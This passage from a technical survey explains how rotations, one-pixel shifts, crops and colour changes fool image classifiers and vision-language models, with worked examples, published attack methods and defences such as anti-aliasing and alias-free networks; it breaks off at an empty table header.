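Suppose that 5% of the transformations in the attack space fool a classifier on a particular image. Its average-case accuracy on that image is 95%. An attacker who makes ten random tries finds an error with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

With a hundred tries, the probability of finding a transformation that causes a misclassification is 99.4%, and an exhaustive search always finds one. An evaluation could therefore report the same classifier's accuracy on this image as 95%, about 60% or 0%, depending on how thorough the search is.

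Even 775 points aren't quite exhaustive, so the true worst-case accuracies may be somewhat lower than the last column of the table.

The same arithmetic suggests that the errors are spread unevenly over the images. On CIFAR-10 a random transformation causes an error 39% of the time. If every image failed at that rate, ten tries would leave $0.609^{10}$, or under 1%, of the images correctly classified, but 20.1% still were. Some images must therefore fail almost anywhere in the attack space, and others only in small parts of it. Engstrom and colleagues found this directly by counting the grid points at which each image was misclassified. Most images had only a few, while a significant fraction failed at 20% of the points or more. On MNIST about a tenth of the correctly classified digits were in the second group.

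### Why following the gradient fails

Gradient methods are the standard tool for pixel attacks and usually come close to the worst perturbation. For rotations and translations, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy less than ten random guesses did on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they reduced it about as much as a single random guess, which is surprising because the method starts from a random guess and is supposed to improve on it.

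Engstrom and colleagues looked into this by plotting the loss for individual images against the angle and the left-right shift. The plots show many separate peaks, most of them low. An attack that follows the gradient uphill from a random point soon reaches the top of a low peak, where the gradient is zero and the network still predicts the right label. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. When they marked which angles fooled an ImageNet network, the bad angles for one image often formed several separate patches with correct predictions between them. A rise in loss from 5 to 6 degrees is therefore little help in finding an error at -20 degrees.

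The loss in pixel space also has multiple local maxima. But in experiments with norm-bounded attacks, different runs tend to end at maxima with similar loss, so it hardly matters which one an attack finds.

The size of the movement is probably one reason for the contrast. The usual pixel limit of 8/255 keeps every allowed image close to the original, so the gradient at the starting point remains fairly accurate. A rotation by 30 degrees moves the content at the middle of a CIFAR-10 image's edge by about 8 pixels. Because interpolation uses only the four nearest pixels, the gradient with respect to the angle comes from differences between neighbouring pixels. It can predict the effect of moving the image by a fraction of a pixel, but not much further.

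Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the number of parameters also matters, and they are probably right. An attack that adjusts only three parameters easily gets stuck at a local maximum of the loss, whereas with 3,072 there is nearly always some direction in which the loss still rises.

How poorly the gradient-based attack does also depends on the network. On MNIST it clearly beat a single random transformation, lowering accuracy to 79.8% compared with 94.2%. It did so again on a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against pixel changes, where it lowered accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 58.3% for random transformations. Even on that network, taking the worst of ten random transformations was a stronger attack, lowering accuracy to 19.4%. Good results against a gradient-based rotation attack are therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a quick check with ten random tries is more informative.

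### Lost content and black corners

Rotating or shifting a picture inside a fixed frame pushes part of it out of view. The errors these attacks cause may therefore come from the missing content rather than from a weakness in the classifier.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training new networks on images padded with black, so that no rotation or shift in the attack space cut anything off. Grid search still lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. The 15.4% is half the accuracy that the ordinary ImageNet network kept under attack.

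The objection has some merit for small shifts. On CIFAR-10, shifts alone lowered accuracy by 26 points in the ordinary setting but only 8 on the black canvas, so lost content, or something else about the image border, may explain much of the drop. That doesn't explain the drop from rotation, which reduced accuracy to 12.4% on the canvas and 24.7% without it. The comparison is loose because the networks were trained on different images.

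Black corners are a separate worry. Ordinary photographs don't have them, and a network might react to the black triangles and not to the rotation. For CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues also filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the adjoining picture. The standard network did a little better on random transformations this way, at 66.4% against 60.8% with black filling, but slightly worse under grid search, at 5.4% against 8.1%. (The 8.1% doesn't match the 2.8% in the main results, although the setup is supposed to be the same. Either number supports the same conclusion.)

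Neither test removes the slight blur that interpolation adds to a rotated image, so the blur could cause some of the errors. It seems unlikely to cause most of them, because nearly all the angles on the grid involve similar blurring and many images are misclassified at only a few angles.

### Gradient search without a fixed range

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, had more success with gradients. Their algorithm, ManiFool, returns to the 2015 question of how small a fooling transformation can be. Exploring a grid outwards gets very slow as the number of parameters grows, so ManiFool follows the gradient instead:

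1. Compute how each pixel value should change to bring the classifier closer to a wrong label.
2. Find the small rotation, shift or other permitted transformation that best matches this change. If the columns of a matrix $J$ describe how the image changes with each parameter, and $f$ is the margin by which the current label leads, the direction is $-J^{+}\nabla f$, where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$.
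3. Apply the transformation, with a step size chosen to lower the margin as much as possible and some momentum from the previous step.
4. Repeat until the label changes.

The program does this once for each of the most probable wrong labels and keeps the smallest transformation that worked.

Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with the older grid method on 1,000 MNIST digits. For shifts, rotations and rescaling combined, the fooling transformations ManiFool found had an average score of 1.26, compared with 1.25 for the grid, and it took 3.1 seconds per image instead of 29.5. For shifts alone, its transformations were about 9% larger than they needed to be, and it saved almost no time.

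This doesn't contradict the poor first-order results above, because the two kinds of attack succeed under different conditions. ManiFool can transform the image without limit until the label changes, and a detour only makes its score somewhat worse. An attack confined to 30 degrees fails if it gets stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the label hasn't changed. The comparison also covers only MNIST and one small network. On ImageNet there was no exhaustive search to compare with, and Engstrom and colleagues question how close ManiFool gets to the true minimum on such rough loss landscapes.

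That caution also applies to the ImageNet results, for which Kanbak and colleagues ran ManiFool on AlexNet (the 2012 network with 60 million parameters) and several VGG and ResNet networks, using 5,000 photographs. In one example, a barely visible transformation changed the predicted class from sorrel horse to basset hound. Deeper networks within a family tolerated larger transformations. The ranking of the networks was slightly different for the smallest fooling transformations than for random ones of a given size, so the network that does best on average may not be the most robust in the worst case.

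### Moving every pixel separately

A rotation moves the whole picture rigidly. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave each pixel its own small displacement, so that the picture bends slightly, like a print on stretched rubber. Their attack, stAdv, looks for the field of displacements $f$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau L_{\text{flow}}(f)$$

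The term $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose. The term $L_{\text{flow}}$ adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, and $\tau$, set to 0.05 in most of the experiments, balances the two terms. Shifting the whole image adds no flow penalty because all neighbours move together, but tearing an edge apart adds a large one.

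The attack produced the chosen wrong label in at least 99.95% of cases on three MNIST networks, and in 99.6% and 98.8% on two CIFAR-10 networks. The largest displacements tended to lie along the outlines of objects. To test whether the results still looked natural, Xiao and colleagues showed paid workers an ImageNet-style photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. The workers picked the altered one 47% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart.

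This attack uses the same bilinear interpolation and the same kind of gradient as the first-order rotation attack that did poorly, but on a 32 × 32 image it can adjust 2,048 parameters instead of three. This is consistent with the idea that gradients fail on rotations because there are so few directions to move in, but it doesn't prove it, since the displacements are also much smaller than those of a 30-degree rotation.

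Bending the image nearly always works and is hard to notice, but the attacker needs the model's gradients and must run a separate optimisation for each image. A rotation is easy to see and sometimes fails, but anyone can make one with a phone. Rotations also happen by accident, unlike this sort of bending.

### Rotation in newer models

The networks above all have designs from 2016 or earlier, but rotation still causes errors in newer ones. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, observe that pretrained vision models often misclassify rotated, scaled or sheared images. Without changing the classifier, they first transform the image, searching for the version that looks most like normal input. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses the same idea and measures accuracy on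 eight fixed rotations, 45 degrees apart. Its tests include CLIP, a widely used model trained on images paired with text.

Most other recent work concerns vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) rotates each image 30 degrees left and right, enlarging the canvas so that nothing is cut off, and deliberately avoids scanning many angles. A thesis on Google's Gemma-3, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), also uses a fixed set of rotations. It claims that fine-tuning on rotated images made the model fully invariant to rotation, but a fixed set of angles cannot establish full invariance.

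These are average-case tests or spot checks at chosen angles. None of them searches for the worst angle for each image, so they don't show how a current model would perform against a 775-point grid.

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested a different task in *RotBench*. They asked models whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro couldn't answer reliably. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) traces part of the problem to the processing that follows the image encoder. A simple classifier using the encoders' internal signals could tell almost perfectly whether an object had been rotated between two views, and it often estimated the rough angle better than the models did in their own answers. But a model that can't name the angle may still recognize the object at every angle, and ignoring orientation is desirable when the task is to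 classify objects such as fire trucks.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, come somewhat closer to testing whether labels stay stable. They showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. For photographs rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 correctly answered yes in 99.0% of cases and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 85.3% (newer models have since replaced both). For handwritten characters from 50 scripts, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, the figures fell to 70.2% and 55.1%. Some of the errors come from the wording of the question, because models did better when asked whether both images contained the same object. The smaller open models answered no for nearly every pair.

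The photograph results are averages over three angles, but they put bounds on the worst case. Qiu and colleagues used 200 photographs, so Gemini's 85.3% means 88 errors in 600 trials. Gemini would be right at all three angles on between 56% of the photographs, if every error fell on a different one, and about 85%, if the same ones failed at every angle. For GPT-5.2 the range is 97% to 99%. Testing only three angles limits how far the worst case can fall below the average, and a search over hundreds of combinations could find far more errors.

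## Cropping and one-pixel shifts

In their grid search, Engstrom and colleagues moved ImageNet photographs by up to 24 pixels. Even a one-pixel shift sometimes changes the predicted label, although nobody can see it and the structure of convolutional networks should make it irrelevant.

### Convolution and downsampling

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image and records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. Because the filter is the same everywhere, shifting the image by three pixels shifts the feature map by three pixels and, apart from the borders, changes nothing else. This property is called shift equivariance. If the network then averages each feature map over all positions, the shift drops out and the output is shift-invariant, meaning that it is the same wherever the object stands. Fukushima made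 essentially this argument in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, as Azulay and Weiss (2018) recount in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

The argument leaves out downsampling. To save computation, most networks repeatedly shrink their feature maps, typically by keeping only every second value in each direction. Take the signal

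$$0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1$$

and keep the first, third, fifth and seventh values. The result is 0, 0, 0, 0. Now shift the signal one place to the left, moving the value that drops off to the other end. It becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same rule gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average has gone from 0 to 1, so averaging over positions at the end can't repair the damage.

This effect is called aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, samples represent a signal faithfully only if they are at least twice as frequent as its fastest oscillation. The signal above completes a cycle every two places, but downsampling leaves one sample per cycle, so the alternation becomes a constant. Aliasing also makes wheels appear to turn backwards in films.

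A network that downsamples once by a factor of two still handles shifts by an even number of pixels correctly. When a network downsamples repeatedly, the factors multiply. Azulay and Weiss tested InceptionResNetV2, which has a total factor of 60, so they expect exact invariance for only one in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ shifts. Other shifts change the network's internal values, but not necessarily the label.

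### How often one pixel changes the prediction

To find out how often the label changes, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and made two versions of each that differed by one pixel. Two of their procedures, or protocols, matter most here:

- In the crop protocol, they cut a random square out of the photograph, as is usual in training, and resized it to 224 × 224 pixels. For the second version they moved the square one pixel diagonally.
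- In the embedding protocol, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random in a black 224 × 224 frame, and then moved it by one pixel. Both versions contain the whole photograph.

The predicted label changed for 5% to 14% of the images under the crop protocol and for 11% to 29% under the embedding protocol. These ranges cover three network designs, with trained versions from two software libraries. They are average-case failure rates, because Azulay and Weiss didn't search for a harmful shift. Some of the changes were between labels whose probabilities weren't close. For the least stable network, a ResNet50, the probability of the originally predicted label changed by 9 percentage points on average under the embedding protocol.

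The networks were trained on randomly placed crops, so they could have learned to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss think they did, but only for pictures resembling their training images. ImageNet has a strong photographer's bias. For example, nearly all its pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face, so a terrier shrunk to 100 pixels in a black frame is unlike anything in training. A one-pixel change altered about 30% of predictions when the embedded photographs were small, but about 10% when they were close to the training size.

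Images can be unusual in ways other than size, so Azulay and Weiss also used a network's internal features to measure how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label for the most typical images, but it did nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even under the crop protocol.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support the same explanation. Adding shrunken or enlarged copies of images to the training set made predictions more stable mainly at the sizes included in training. A network without downsampling was perfectly invariant when small photographs were shifted on a black background, although it had never seen photographs of that size. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a comparable network with downsampling. Avoiding downsampling would take far too much computation on images the size of ImageNet's.

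### Cyclic and realistic shifts

In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave the frame on one side reappear on the other, as in the worked example above. This preserves all the content, which makes cyclic shifts convenient for proofs, but it can put the top of a tree below its roots. In a realistic shift, a window of fixed size moves across a larger photograph, much as a camera's view changes when it turns slightly. When the window moves one pixel to the right, the image loses a column of pixels on the left and gains a new one on the right.

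Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, use two measures of how a classifier responds to shifts. Write $s_\Delta(x)$ for image $x$ shifted by $\Delta$, and $D$ for the set of allowed shifts. Then

$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta}\big[\mathbf{1}[\hat y(s_\Delta(x)) = \hat y(x)]\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\Delta \in D} \mathbf{1}[\hat y(s_\Delta(x)) = \hat y(x)]\Big]$$

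Consistency is the probability that a random shift leaves the prediction unchanged. Adversarial robustness is the share of images whose prediction stays the same under every allowed shift. These measures resemble average-case and worst-case accuracy, but they compare the classifier's predictions with each other instead of with the true label, so a classifier that gives every image the same label scores 100% on both.

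### Large pretrained models

Shifman and Weiss tested whether enough varied training data makes networks robust without special design. They used two models trained on very large image collections: DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, and open-CLIP, which learned from two billion images paired with text. They compared these with networks trained on ImageNet alone. For the test, they chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the labelled object stays in view wherever a 224 × 224 crop is taken from the 256 × 256 image.

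Shifman and Weiss report in the summary of their paper that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before choosing a label. They counted a change as significant if it altered which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class had the most similar representation. This test is very demanding because, among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the one in question, so a tiny change can reorder them while the label stays "golf ball". The result matters for image search, but it doesn't mean that 40% of images get a new label.

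The table separates the two kinds of result. All figures are percentages and all shifts are realistic ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Same label, random 1-pixel shift | Same label, worst 1-pixel shift | Same label, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Same nearest picture, worst 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 69.8 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 65.6 |
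| open-CLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 62.4 |

An attacker who can only shift an image by one pixel could therefore change DINOv2's label for about one photograph in 15, and open-CLIP's for about one in seven. The gap may partly reflect method, since open-CLIP's accuracy came from a vote among the most similar labelled images and DINOv2's from a trained linear classifier. As with rotations, the failures are concentrated in a minority of images. If DINOv2's 2.4% failure rate applied independently to each of the eight possible one-pixel shifts, only 82% of images would survive all eight, rather than the observed 93.5%.

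These figures suggest that accurate classifiers tend to keep their labels under small shifts, but that neither data scale nor augmentation has made them fully invariant. ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, was about as stable as DINOv2 and much more stable than open-CLIP. The models differ in design as well as data, so the comparison can't show how much the extra data helped.

Newer measurements on vision-language models show a similar pattern. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-VL-2B multiple-choice questions about images. Cyclic shifts changed its answer in 6.2% of trials, but for 16.8% of the images at least one tested shift changed it. Padding and cropping changed the answer in 6.5% of trials, and at least once for 16.9% of the images. Larger models answered more questions correctly but were no more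 stable.

An average score can hide such changes because some of them turn a wrong answer into a right one. In the same experiment, shifts made 694 correct answers wrong and corrected 618 wrong ones. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a cyclic shift barely changed how well DINOv2's features could be used to divide pictures into labelled regions, with the average score going from 0.762 to 0.760. This result calls for caution because the averages don't show how many individual pictures got better or worse.

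### Changing the size of the crop

An attacker who crops a photograph can choose the size and position of the window. A 224 × 224 window has 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible positions in a 256 × 256 image. If the window can be a square with sides of 200 to 256 pixels, there are 63,365 possible crops. Each crop must then be resized to the network's input size, which also changes how large the object appears.

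Azulay and Weiss came closest to testing crop size in another protocol, where they kept an embedded photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 × 100 to 101 × 101. For small photographs, this was roughly as harmful as a one-pixel shift, changing about 30% of the newer networks' predictions. However, they made a single random change rather than searching over many. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) tried all 441 crop positions up to 10 pixels from the centre of each image, but held the size fixed. An attack that searches over both size and position would cover both tests and should find at least as many errors as a search over position alone.

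*Adversarial example generation with AdaBelief Optimizer and Crop Invariance* (2021) reports that random crops within a certain range left networks' average loss and accuracy close to those for the original images, which it calls a "crop-invariant property". Because this result is an average, it does not rule out individual crops that cause errors. The paper did not search for such crops, and instead used the property to build better norm-bounded attacks.

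### Blurring before downsampling

In signal processing, the standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before downsampling it. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) showed how to add this blur to existing networks. Many of them shrink feature maps by max-pooling, which takes the larger of two neighbouring values and keeps every second result. Zhang's example is the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The maxima of its neighbouring values are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Keeping every second maximum gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the signal is first shifted by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

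Zhang inserts a blur between the two steps. It replaces each maximum with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, giving 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and so on. Keeping every second value then yields 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The two results still differ, but both average 0.75.

On ImageNet, blurring raised a ResNet50's consistency between two randomly shifted crops from 89.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10 with cyclic shifts, where the strongest blur raised the consistency of a network trained without shifted images from 88.1% to 98.1%. When training included random shifts, blurring raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8%, while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

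Zhang also measured worst-case accuracy under shifts on CIFAR-10. The network with the strongest blur and no augmentation did better than the ordinary network with augmentation. The blur added about 12% to the running time. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, refined the method by adapting the strength of the blur to the image's content.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks themselves and found that shifting a small embedded photograph by one pixel still changed the prediction about 15% of the time. They blame the nonlinear steps between convolutions, which can reintroduce rapid oscillations after the blur has removed them. In their example, a row of seven values has a single spike in either the fourth or the third place. After blurring and downsampling, the two versions become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, which both add up to 8.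 If the next step passes on only values above 5, it produces nothing in the first case and a 6 in the second.

### Alias-free networks

Michaeli and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinear steps with quadratic functions. The usual steps have sharp corners, which create arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite number of samples can represent the result exactly. A quadratic function at most doubles the highest frequency, so their modified ConvNeXt resamples each feature map more finely, applies the quadratic, removes the frequencies that the original grid can't represent, and returns to that grid. With a matching change to the layers that rescale the values, the output is provably invariant to cyclic shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

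Fractional shifts matter because a moving camera rarely shifts a scene by a whole number of pixels. An earlier method, from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020), doesn't cover them. It leaves the aliasing in place and has the network select which set of samples to keep. If the rule is to keep the set with the larger values, for instance, the alternating signal of zeros and ones gives 1, 1, 1, 1 however many whole pixels it moves. But a half-pixel shift changes the values themselves, so the rule is applied to different sets. The table gives worst-case accuracy on ImageNet under cyclic shifts of up to about 31 pixels.

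| Network | Unshifted | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst shift in half-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 76.6% | 73.7% |
| With adaptive choice of samples | 82.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The alias-free network lost one point of ordinary accuracy. It also took five times as long to train and over six times as long to run, though Michaeli and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap. On images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions, shift attacks reduced the other two networks' accuracy by a larger share as the degradation got worse, but they did not reduce the alias-free network's accuracy. This fits the finding that learned invariance is weakest on unfamiliar images.

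No such guarantee is possible for realistic shifts, because a large enough shift moves the object out of the picture. In the search over 441 crops, the alias-free network was still 2.9 points more accurate than the ordinary one. Shifman and Weiss found that its predicted label stayed the same under every realistic one-pixel shift for 97.3% of their photographs. It also retrieved the same nearest picture for 89.8%, compared with 62.4% for DINOv2.

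Vision transformers, the design behind DINOv2, have a related weakness. They cut the image into square patches, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) adapted the alias-free approach to XCiT, a transformer whose form of attention (the step that combines information from different patches) is compatible with shifts. On ImageNet, the small standard XCiT's predictions stayed the same under 91.4% of random whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% under the worst shift. The alias-free version's accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, again with extra computation.

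Some recent work overlooks aliasing. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) adds averaging over positions to standard pretrained networks and describes the result as translation-invariant "by construction". That can't be exactly true if the networks still downsample in the usual way. ResNet50 already averages over positions, yet it was among the networks that failed the one-pixel tests.

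### Choosing the crop by a fixed rule

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that leaves the classifier as it is. They call it robust inference by crop selection, and it works on each image as follows:

1. Compute a score for every possible $k \times k$ crop of the $n \times n$ image, using only the pixels inside that crop.
2. Discard every crop at the edge of the range and every crop that doesn't score higher than its eight neighbours.
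3. Pass the highest-scoring remaining crop to the classifier.

If the image shifts by one pixel, the selected crop usually moves with it and keeps the same contents and score, so the classifier receives exactly the same input as before. The score doesn't have to locate the object. One version multiplies the pixels by fixed random weights, adds the results and takes the remainder after a division. Another uses a simple filter that responds to blobs.

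The bound comes from counting crops. Along each axis there are $n-k+1$ possible positions. If the attacker may shift the image by up to $\Delta$ pixels either way, the shifted versions together contain $n-k+1+2\Delta$ positions, of which $n-k+1-2\Delta$ appear in all of them. When the best crop is one of the shared ones, every version selects it and the attack fails. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, then

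$$\text{adversarial robustness} \ge \left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and one-pixel shifts, the bound is $(83/87)^2$, or about 91%. Actual robustness can be higher because a classifier often gives the same label to two different crops. The bound applies to a share of images, so it doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular image. Real scoring rules also satisfy the assumption about where the best crop falls only approximately.

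With this method, DINOv2 kept the same label under every one-pixel shift for about 98.7% of the photographs, up from 93.5%, and retrieved the same nearest picture for about 95%, up from 62.4%. Its accuracy fell from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%, depending on the scoring rule. A small ConvNeXt lost more accuracy, dropping from 78.3% to about 73%. Smaller crops improve the bound but give the classifier less of the picture.

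The method handles only whole-pixel shifts, and its guarantee weakens quickly as the shifts get larger. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the bound is 42%. The measured figure for DINOv2 was still about 90%, but it was already 84% without crop selection.

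## Attacks by brightness, contrast and colour

Unlike rotations, shifts and crops, changes in brightness, contrast and colour alter a picture's pixel values without moving its content within the frame. A passing cloud, a camera's automatic exposure or a photo filter can cause these changes, and they rarely make people misidentify an object.

### The formulas, with one pixel worked through

Take an orange pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) on the 0-to-1 scale. One formula covers both brightness and contrast:

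$$x' = \text{clip}(c\,x + b)$$

Here $b$ sets the brightness and $c$ the contrast, and clipping changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Adding $b = 0.1$ to (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.3). Multiplying the original values by $c = 1.5$ instead gives (1.2, 0.6, 0.3), which clipping reduces to (1, 0.6, 0.3). Setting $b = 0.5(1-c)$ with $c > 1$ raises contrast around middle grey, so light values get lighter and dark ones darker. With $c = 1.5$, the result is (0.95, 0.35, 0.05).

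A gamma change raises each value to a power:

$$x' = x^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$ the pixel darkens to (0.64, 0.16, 0.04), and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it lightens to about (0.89, 0.63, 0.45). Black and white don't change, and all other values stay between them, so the result never needs clipping.

Hue and saturation need other coordinates. The HSV system describes a colour by its hue $H$ (the position on a colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation $S$ (how colourful it is) and its value $V$ (the largest of the three original numbers). The orange pixel has $V = 0.8$, $S = (0.8 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75$ and $H \approx 0.056$, between red and yellow. A colour shift changes the first two coordinates and keeps the third:

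$$H' = (H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S' = \text{clip}(S + \delta_S), \qquad V' = V$$

Rotating the hue by a third of the colour wheel makes the pixel green, at (0.2, 0.8, 0.4). Lowering the saturation by 0.25 instead gives a duller orange, (0.8, 0.53, 0.4).

Keeping $V$ fixed doesn't keep the apparent brightness fixed. Pure yellow and pure blue both have $V = 1$, but the blue looks much darker. A hue shift can therefore turn a light yellow object into a dark blue one while leaving a grey background unchanged.

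### Clipping and the cost of a search

Subtracting $b$ and dividing by $c$ would undo a change of brightness and contrast, but clipping makes the change irreversible. If $b = 0.2$, values of 0.85 and 0.95 both become 1, and darkening the picture again turns both into 0.8. This erases the texture of a cloud or a white dress. Very low contrast also erases detail once the values are rounded, since $c = 0.1$ reduces 256 levels to about 26. Errors at such settings may be due to missing information, as when a rotation pushes part of an object out of the frame.

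A brightness change has one parameter, and brightness and contrast together have two, so searching them takes little compute. Trying every combination of 21 brightness and 21 contrast settings takes 441 images, fewer than the 775 in the rotation grid of Engstrom and colleagues. A search over brightness alone can be exhaustive, because a shift of up to 0.1 of the pixel range in either direction has only 51 whole-number values on the 0-to-255 scale. A finite grid of angles cannot give the same assurance for rotations.

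### Random shifts of hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that people name objects by shape more than by colour, so a classifier should recognize an object in any colour. Their attack shifts the hue of all pixels by the same amount, and likewise the saturation, which leaves the outlines intact. For each image, it makes up to 1,000 tries:

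1. Draw a hue shift at random from the whole colour wheel.
2. Draw a saturation shift at random from a range that is zero on the first try and widens steadily.
3. Stop if the classifier gives the wrong label, and otherwise try again.

The widening range favours images that are about as colourful as the original. The attacker needs only the predicted label.

On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, from 93.6% on unaltered images to 5.7%. The network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained against pixel changes did hardly better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG16 trained on both the original images and randomly colour-shifted copies fell from 89.9% to 69.1%.

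The first try, which changes only the hue, fooled the ordinary VGG16 on just over 14% of the images. Nearly all of the attack's success therefore came from repeated searching. Attempts to force a specific wrong label worked in 35.4% of cases, or for about three of the nine wrong labels per image, although the attack has only two parameters.

### One colour function for the whole image

A large hue shift can produce a green sky or a purple meadow. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) wanted changes that people would be less likely to notice. Their attack, ReColorAdv, applies one function $f$ to the colour of every pixel. Pixels of the same colour must all change to the same new colour, but reds may change differently from blues. Uniform changes of brightness, contrast, hue and saturation are special cases of $f$.

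The program stores $f$ at a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. It works mainly in CIELUV, a colour system with one coordinate for lightness and two for colour, in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The grid has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points with three coordinates each, so $f$ has 49,152 adjustable numbers, 16 times the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Although the same $f$ applies to the whole image, it can be far more flexible than a uniform tint.

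Two restrictions limit this freedom. No coordinate may change by more than 6% of its range, and a penalty discourages similar colours from moving in different directions. With $g_j$ and $g_k$ for neighbouring grid points, the program minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f, x) + \lambda \sum_{j,k} \big\|(f(g_j) - g_j) - (f(g_k) - g_k)\big\|_2$$

The first term falls as the correct label loses its lead over the others, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The penalty is important in a photograph where few pixels have exactly the same colour, because without it the attack could change many pixels almost independently.

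ReColorAdv follows the gradient for 300 steps, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. It reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0%. A version using red, green and blue values reduced accuracy to 5.9% and left visible green blotches in the example that Laidlaw and Feizi print. For ImageNet, they show altered photographs that fooled an Inception-v4 network but give no success rate.

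A network trained with TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' defence against pixel changes, had 59.2% accuracy under ReColorAdv, down from 84.4%. The accuracy of Mądry's network under random hue shifts was 8.4%. The networks differ, but the size of the colour changes is the more likely explanation for the gap. ReColorAdv makes small changes, not very far outside the range used in pixel training, whereas a hue shift can turn red into green.

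### Recolouring by region

People accept a wall or a curtain in almost any colour, but not a person's skin. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, built this into an attack. A separate network first divides the picture into regions and labels each as one of 150 types. ColorFool then changes the colours according to the type of region:

- People keep their original colours.
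- Plants, water and sky change only within a range of colours that people consider natural for them.
- Everything else can take any colour.

The attack applies random colour shifts that leave lightness unchanged. It starts with small shifts and makes them larger with each try until the predicted label changes. Like the hue attack, it needs only the classifier's output.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested it on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three per class, and reran the hue and saturation attack for comparison. The table shows how often each attack changed the predicted label. The last column is for images made to fool ResNet50 and then shown to AlexNet.

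| Attack | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | AlexNet | From ResNet50 to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
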